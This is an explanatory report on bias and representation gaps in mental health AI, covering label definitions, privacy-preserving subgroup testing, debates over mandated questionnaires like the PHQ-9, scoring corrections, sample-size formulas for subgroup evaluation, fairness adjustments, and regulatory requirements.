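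A stronger version of this argument is that how researchers define a disorder matters more than whom they include. If a label misrepresents distress among Black women, recruiting twice as many of them will produce twice as many misleading labels. The Facebook study of depression is consistent with this concern, because a model trained only on Black users' posts still predicted their depression scores poorly. Mathur and colleagues take a more moderate position. They accept that audits by race and gender can be useful and want researchers to study the social context as well.

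Advocates of more diverse data accept part of the criticism. Arora and colleagues give the example of an ethnic group that appears in a dataset in the right proportion but whose members are more likely to have the wrong diagnosis. Counting people does not replace questioning the labels, but it is one of the best ways to find out which labels to question, because researchers need to know who is in the data to discover that a definition fails one group. The Facebook study could show the difference only because its participants had stated their race.

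### Involving patients in the choice of data

Patients could help decide which questions to ask, how to word them, who sees the answers and when to delete them, but this has been rare. Zidaru, Morrow and Stockley (2021), in *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health*, reviewed 144 articles on public engagement with mental health AI and found only five that really pursued patient involvement. Others used surveys, interviews or user testing, which let patients comment but don't necessarily give them a say in the design. The search covered only articles in English and dates from December 2020, so the number will have grown since then.

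STANDING Together had two patients among its investigators and a 12-member public committee that met quarterly. The committee helped shape the scope and wording of the recommendations, but nobody has tested whether its involvement will change which groups appear in datasets.

Centre for Mental Health's briefing *Digital and AI tools in mental health care* (November 2026) argues that developers must design new tools with communities to avoid entrenching inequalities.

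Patients might also choose different questions than researchers would. If the British Muslims who felt that therapists had ignored their faith helped write a form, they might include a question about whether the patient would like to discuss religion in therapy.

### Testing for bias without holding the labels

A developer does not always need to know which group each patient belongs to. A hospital can run the model on its own records, count the true cases the model found and missed in each group, and send back only the totals. The developer can then calculate sensitivity by group from these totals, or from the combined totals of several hospitals.

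Totals can still identify people when the numbers are tiny. One safeguard is to withhold small counts, but that hides the groups with the least data. Another, called differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. At a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by one or two cases. That would shift the estimate by only one or two percentage points if the model found 40 of 100 cases, but could shift it by 10 to 20 points if the model found four of ten. The noise therefore distorts estimates most in small groups, where they are already least certain.

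Some developers guess the labels from names, neighbourhoods or writing style instead. Guessing needs no new questions, but it assigns people an ethnicity or religion without asking them, and errors make differences look smaller. For two groups of equal size, if the guesses are equally accurate in both and the errors are unrelated to the model's performance, then:

observed gap = true gap × (2 × accuracy of the guesses − 1)

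The program that guessed Twitter users' race was correct about 82% of the time. At that accuracy, a true gap of 20 points would look like a gap of about 13 points.

Developers can also search for failures without group labels. They sort patients into clusters with similar records and look for clusters in which the model makes unusually many errors. A cluster of patients with short records and frequent changes of address might include many recent migrants, but someone would have to ask the patients to find out.

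A separate test panel avoids much of the guesswork. Volunteers state their own race, religion or migration history, agree to its use for testing and can withdraw later. The Facebook study recruited its 868 participants in a similar way. Volunteers may differ from ordinary patients, but only a few hundred people have to give the most sensitive answers, they choose to do so, and a hospital does not need to record this information for every patient.

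## How could outcome measures and AI evaluations be changed?

Research teams often choose different measures of whether people are ill or getting better. *Common measures or common metrics?* (De Beurs, Boehnke and Fried, 2022) cites a review of 163 therapy studies that used 435 different outcome measures, 371 of them only once. This variety is a particular problem for research on small groups. For example, a developer may need to combine several studies to get data on enough refugees to test a model, which is hard if each study asked different questions.

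### Four questionnaires for everyone

In 2020 two large research funders, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust in Britain, announced that they would require particular questionnaires in studies of depression and anxiety. A group of funders and journals now recommends four: the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, the RCADS-25 (for anxiety and depression in children and adolescents) and the WHODAS 2.0 (for how far health problems interfere with daily life). The main reason, according to *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health* (Krause, Gosling and colleagues, 2026), is that mental health researchers use more than 4,200 outcome measures, and fewer than half of depression studies report results that can be combined.

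Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* requires teams that collect new data on depression or anxiety to use at least one of the four measures, but they can add others, choose a different main outcome and ask for an exemption. They must keep the answer to each question as well as the total score. This helps with representation gaps because researchers need the individual answers to check a question for bias.

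The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) is piloting the same measures and lets teams opt out. The minimum data in CIHR's *Common Measures in Mental Health Research* include only two personal details, age and sex at birth. Even if researchers combined hundreds of studies that collected only this minimum, they couldn't compare people by ethnicity, migration status or faith.

### The case against a mandate

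In *Editorial Perspective*, Patalay and Fried objected to the 2020 announcement within months. Their first complaint was that nobody had shown the four questionnaires work in every setting. The PHQ-9, for example, began as a screening tool, not as a way to track patients during treatment. Of more than 30 population studies in the UK, two used the PHQ-9, two used the GAD-7 and none used the other two.

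They also argued that short forms narrow what researchers look for. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms, while the common depression scales together cover more than 50. Funders allow extra questionnaires, but a long population survey may have room for only one, so the required form could displace a more suitable questionnaire.

Their third argument is that using the same scale in every trial can produce false agreement, because nobody will notice if a treatment helps only with the symptoms on that scale. *Measuring depression severity in global mental health* (Weobong, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in Goa, India, that used two scales. At the end of treatment, patients scored as moderately severe on the Beck Depression Inventory but not on the PHQ-9. The researchers would have missed this discrepancy if they had used only one scale.

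*An anthropological critique of psychiatric rating scales* (Armstrong and Byrom, 2024) criticises how the PHQ-9 was developed. Psychiatrists funded by the drug company Pfizer took the questions from the American diagnostic manual and revised them in interviews with 450 patients, but their paper gives no details of what the patients said or how the questions changed. In later research, patients said the form left out irritation, libido and fluctuations in mood.

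Armstrong and Byrom accept that the PHQ-9 usually leads to the same diagnosis as a long interview, at least in rich Western countries. But in *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?*, Kohrt, Gurung and colleagues (2025) cite a large pooled analysis in which 24% of people scored at or above the cut-off of 10, while only 12% had major depression according to a structured clinical interview. At least half of those who reached the cut-off were therefore false positives.

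Patalay and Fried wanted funders to test measures before mandating them, and to approve a wider set. They feared that a mandate would be hard to reverse. Their case for testing is persuasive, but for small groups a mandate may do more good than harm. The PHQ-9 would be no better tested among Somali refugees if every team had chosen its own questionnaire, and using the same one makes it easier to collect responses from enough refugees to test it.

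### Continually updated reviews

Some of that checking has begun. *METHODS develops a living evidence synthesis platform for the psychometric properties*, from the Paris research centre CRESS, announces a two-year project to review the evidence on all four measures. The project started in December 2025 with funding from Wellcome. Armstrong, one of the PHQ-9's critics, leads the project's work with people who have experienced mental illness.

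*Living Evidence Synthesis of the Measurement Properties of Mental Health Patient-Reported Outcome* describes how Patlán-Hernández, Zareen and colleagues search for new studies every three months and sort them by questionnaire, population, setting and the property tested, such as reliability. They then pick sets of similar studies, review them in depth and grade the quality of the evidence. A free website will let researchers look up, for instance, how well the GAD-7 works in a particular population.

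In July 2026, Krause and colleagues were still describing what the project would produce, so the reviews will arrive more than five years after the funders' announcement, although Patalay and Fried wanted the evidence to come first. The reviews can also only cover existing studies. If no one has compared how Sikhs and Christians answer the PHQ-9, the website will have no comparison to report, but showing that gap may persuade a funder to pay for the study.

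### Changing how answers are scored

Some faults can be corrected without changing the questions. The size of a reliable change is an example. Obbarius, van Maasakkers and colleagues (2017), in *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, calculate it as:

reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is how consistently the questions measure the same thing. The PHQ-9's original validation found a standard deviation of 6.1 and a reliability of 0.89. With these figures, the threshold for reliable change is 5.6, so a score must change by at least 6 points. If a translation had a reliability of only 0.80, the threshold would be 7.6, and a service that kept the 6-point rule would count some random variation as improvement. Correcting the threshold requires only a sample of people who use the translation.

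Biased questions need a more elaborate correction, which gives each group its own item parameters. Reich and colleagues used a model of this kind to compare Turkish immigrants with other Germans:

chance of choosing a given answer or a higher one = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(severity − *b*)))

Here *b* is the severity at which half of people choose that answer or a higher one, and *a* is how sharply the chance rises around that point. Suppose that for the appetite question *a* is 2, and *b* for the answer "more than half the days" is 1.5 in one group and 1.0 in another. At a severity of 1.0, 27% of the first group would choose at least that answer, compared with 50% of the second. The answer is weaker evidence of depression in the second group, so the model gives it a different meaning in each group when estimating a person's severity.

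To put both groups on one scale, the model requires anchor items, which are questions that work the same way in both. To find them, Reich and colleagues tested each question on the assumption that the others were fair, set aside any that failed, and repeated this until no more did. The method fails if every question is biased in the same direction. It also requires a few hundred people from each group, and a clinic has to know a patient's group to score the form. Two patients with identical answers could then get different scores because of their ethnicity, which a service would find hard to explain to them. The adjustment would not be worthwhile for the Turkish immigrants, whose totals barely changed.

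De Beurs and colleagues suggest that researchers keep their different questionnaires and convert the results to T scores:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − population average) / population standard deviation

A T score of 60 is one standard deviation above average on any questionnaire. Most people score near zero on depression scales, which distorts T scores calculated with the simple formula, so researchers often use free conversion tables based on a statistical model instead. The tables do not remove bias, so if a group under-reports its symptoms, its T scores will also be too low.

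Scores also depend on the reference population. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries for 6 Frequently Used Depression* uses a scale on which the US general population averages 50. Comparing each ethnic group with its own average, even to be fairer, would hide differences between groups, because every group would then average 50. In Amsterdam, this would have hidden the higher rate of depression among people of Turkish origin.

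### Local questionnaires

A questionnaire designed for one population can include symptoms that the standard forms omit. *Improving recognition of common mental health disorders in Cambodia* describes a brief screening form that researchers developed with 498 patients and a committee of local health workers and policymakers. They drew possible questions from the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the C-SSI, then looked for the combination that best predicted depression, anxiety and trauma. But they judged the questions against two other questionnaires rather than diagnostic interviews, so the new form may share those questionnaires' faults.

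Standard forms sometimes work well after careful adaptation. *Psychometric Evaluation of Screens for Common Mental Disorders, Severe Mental Disorders* supports using seven measures, including ones for depression and anxiety, with adults in Mozambican health care. The evidence is harder to interpret in Uganda, where few people had high scores on the GAD-7. *Prevalence of anxiety symptoms in a Ugandan population sample and psychometric properties* gives three possible explanations, which the scores alone cannot distinguish: anxiety disorders may be uncommon there, the survey may have missed the most anxious people, or the questions may need local expressions for anxiety.

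Kohrt and colleagues recommend interviewing a sample of people in each population to find the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition who score below the cut-off). Researchers can then correct the overall rate:

true rate = (share above cut-off + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 24% of a group score above the cut-off, and interviews show a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%. The corrected rate of depression is (0.24 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.84 − 1), or about 12%. If another group had the same true rate and sensitivity but a specificity of 78%, about 30% of its members would score above the cut-off, and that group would wrongly appear more depressed. The correction works for a group's rate but doesn't show which members are mislabelled, so a developer cannot use it to clean training data.

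Local questionnaires take time and money to develop, and their scores are hard to compare with results from elsewhere. Researchers can avoid much of the comparison problem by adding local questions to a standard form and scoring them separately.

### Personal goals and extra questions

Patients can also choose what to measure. In goal-based approaches, a patient names one or more goals, such as "go to the mosque without panicking", and rates progress on each, often from 0 to 10, so nobody has to predict what matters to people of a particular faith or culture. But a score of 7 refers to different things for different patients, so researchers cannot test the scores for measurement invariance. A model trained on them would learn to predict satisfaction with progress rather than any particular symptom.

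A question about daily life would be easier to add. The original PHQ asked how difficult the patient's problems had made it to work, look after things at home or get along with people. Armstrong and Byrom point out that this question predicted a clinical diagnosis well but isn't routinely used. The question doesn't assume that distress takes a particular form, although a person's answer will depend on how much work and care for others they have to do.

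Questions about discrimination could help explain why one group recovers less often than another. *Racism in obstetric care* tested such questions in maternity care and found that they worked similarly for Black and Hispanic respondents, with one possible exception. Discrimination is not a symptom, so researchers should keep the answers out of the depression score. They would need to test any question about spiritual distress, such as feeling abandoned by God, in each faith and include a "does not apply" option.

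Each added question takes time. Obbarius and colleagues assume that patients answer 3.75 questions a minute, so five more would add 80 seconds to every session. Their standard set has 47 questions at the start of treatment, 19 at each later check and 45 once a year. None of its background questions covers ethnicity, migration or religion.

### When patients do not return the second form

Even a well-chosen questionnaire cannot measure improvement if patients complete it only once. Blenkiron and Goldsmith (2019), in *Patient-reported outcome measures in community mental health teams*, collected forms from 245 patients in York and Selby, northern England, and planned to repeat them three months later. Only 32 (13%) returned the second set, and their average PHQ-9 score had fallen from 16.8 to 12.6.

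Blenkiron and Goldsmith suggest that the results may apply more widely because the 32 had similar starting scores to the other 213. But starting scores do not show who later improved. If the other 213 did not improve, the average fall across all 245 was about half a point, compared with 4.2 among the 32.

Blenkiron and Goldsmith think staff were more to blame than patients for missing forms. Patients received the first set by post and staff asked for it again at the appointment, but the second set depended on staff remembering to ask. Some professionals returned one set of forms, while others returned as many as 50. Asking patients to complete the forms at every session, as NHS Talking Therapies does, would help because there would still be a recent score for patients who drop out.

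The study has no results by ethnicity, and the area was 95% White British. If the patients matched the local population, about 12 of the 245 were not White British, and only one or two of those 12 would have had a second score.

Researchers can give more weight to responses from groups with lower response rates. If 40% of one group and 10% of another respond, each response counts 2.5 times in the first group and 10 times in the second. This restores each group to its original size but assumes that the people who responded are typical of their group. If mainly those who felt better responded, the result will still be too optimistic.

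### What a subgroup evaluation should report

Before testing a model, developers should set the cut-off that the clinic will use. For each group, they should then report the number of true cases, the share of those cases that the model found, and the share of people without the condition that it flagged. They should also check calibration by comparing the number of cases the model predicted with the number that occurred.

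Every figure needs a margin of error, and people whose group is unknown should have their own row. Developers should also report how many people in each group have no known outcome. If a model found 80 of 100 known cases but missed all 20 unrecorded cases among people who had moved away, its true sensitivity would be 67%, not 80%.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the margin of error gives the number of true cases needed to measure a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*:

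cases = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If sensitivity is about 80% and the margin of error is 5 percentage points, the evaluation needs about 246 cases from that group alone (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025).

| Margin of error | True cases needed | Patients needed if 10% have the condition | Patients needed if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
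| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

The formula assumes that each case is a different person. Ten visits by one patient provide less information than one visit each by ten patients. Comparing groups takes even more cases. A developer needs about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% in one and 70% in the other.

Few mental health datasets have that many cases from a small minority. A developer who cannot find more should publish the raw counts and say that the result is too uncertain to show whether the model is safe for that group.

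### Correcting a model with separate cut-offs

If an evaluation finds a gap, developers can try to close it by adjusting the model. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, using video interviews with 73 people in the United States, 51 of whom had a recent mental health condition. They used models to look for signs of illness in people's faces, voices and words, and in heart rates that software estimated from the video.

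Before any correction, the models generally performed better for men than for women, and for White participants than for Black or Asian ones. But they also performed better for older people than for the younger majority, and usually for people with less education. A group's size and social advantage therefore did not reliably predict how accurate the models were for that group.

Jiang and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off and measured the effect with the equalised odds ratio. This is the smaller of two numbers:

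lowest group sensitivity / highest group sensitivity

lowest group false positive rate / highest group false positive rate

A ratio of 1 means that sensitivity and false positive rates are the same in every group. The correction raised the ratio for gender, race, age and education, even when it adjusted for only one of them. But accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell by an average of 0.06.

That average does not show which groups lost accuracy. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another, with equal false positive rates. Raising the second group to 80% would give a perfect ratio, but so would lowering the first to 60%, which would help neither group. Developers should therefore publish each group's results before and after a correction. When researchers rebalanced Twitter data on depression, for example, accuracy rose slightly for men of colour and fell for every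 other group.

The study was also too small to support firm conclusions. Its significance tests compared repeated splits of the same 73 people, so they are weak evidence about new patients. The analyses by race left out two Hispanic participants and four recorded as "other", and the analysis by gender left out two non-binary participants. All participants spoke English as a first language.

Like group-specific scoring, separate cut-offs work only if the clinic knows each patient's group. A patient with no recorded ethnicity has no cut-off.

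### Why reweighting cannot repair a biased label

Reweighting makes errors in one group count more during training. It can help when a model performs poorly on a small group whose signs of illness differ from everyone else's, but it does not correct wrong labels.

In the earlier example, staff record only 40% of a group's suicide attempts, so the model learns a risk of 4% instead of 10%. If the developer makes each of the group's 1,000 patients count five times, the model still learns a risk of 4%, because the weighted number of recorded attempts rises from 40 to 200 while the weighted number of patients rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

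A developer could give extra weight only to the recorded attempts. That would raise the predicted risk, but choosing the right weight requires knowing how many attempts staff missed, which the records do not show. The model would still learn only what recorded attempts look like. If staff mostly miss attempts by people who rarely see a doctor, the model would raise the predicted risk for the wrong patients.

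Setting a separate cut-off for each group has the same weakness. It can equalise the share of recorded cases that the model finds in each group, yet leave a large difference between groups in the share it finds of all cases, recorded or not.

Better labels have to come from new information, such as interviews with a random sample of patients that includes people whose records show no illness. Interviews can be biased too. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnosed psychotic disorders disproportionately often in African Americans, even in structured interviews. Developers should therefore check whether interviewers from different backgrounds who do not know a patient's score reach the same diagnosis.

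### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe any steps they took to make the model fair. The checklist covers only what researchers report, so a study can satisfy it even if the model performs badly for one group.

Regulators' demands depend on how they classify a product. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI medical devices submit results broken down by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Draft guidance is not binding, and an app that offers general wellness support without claiming to diagnose or treat illness may not count as a medical device.

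The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. Like the Act's data rules, this requirement does not apply yet. The Act, the American draft and TRIPOD+AI set no minimum number of cases for each group, so developers have to decide how much evidence is enough.
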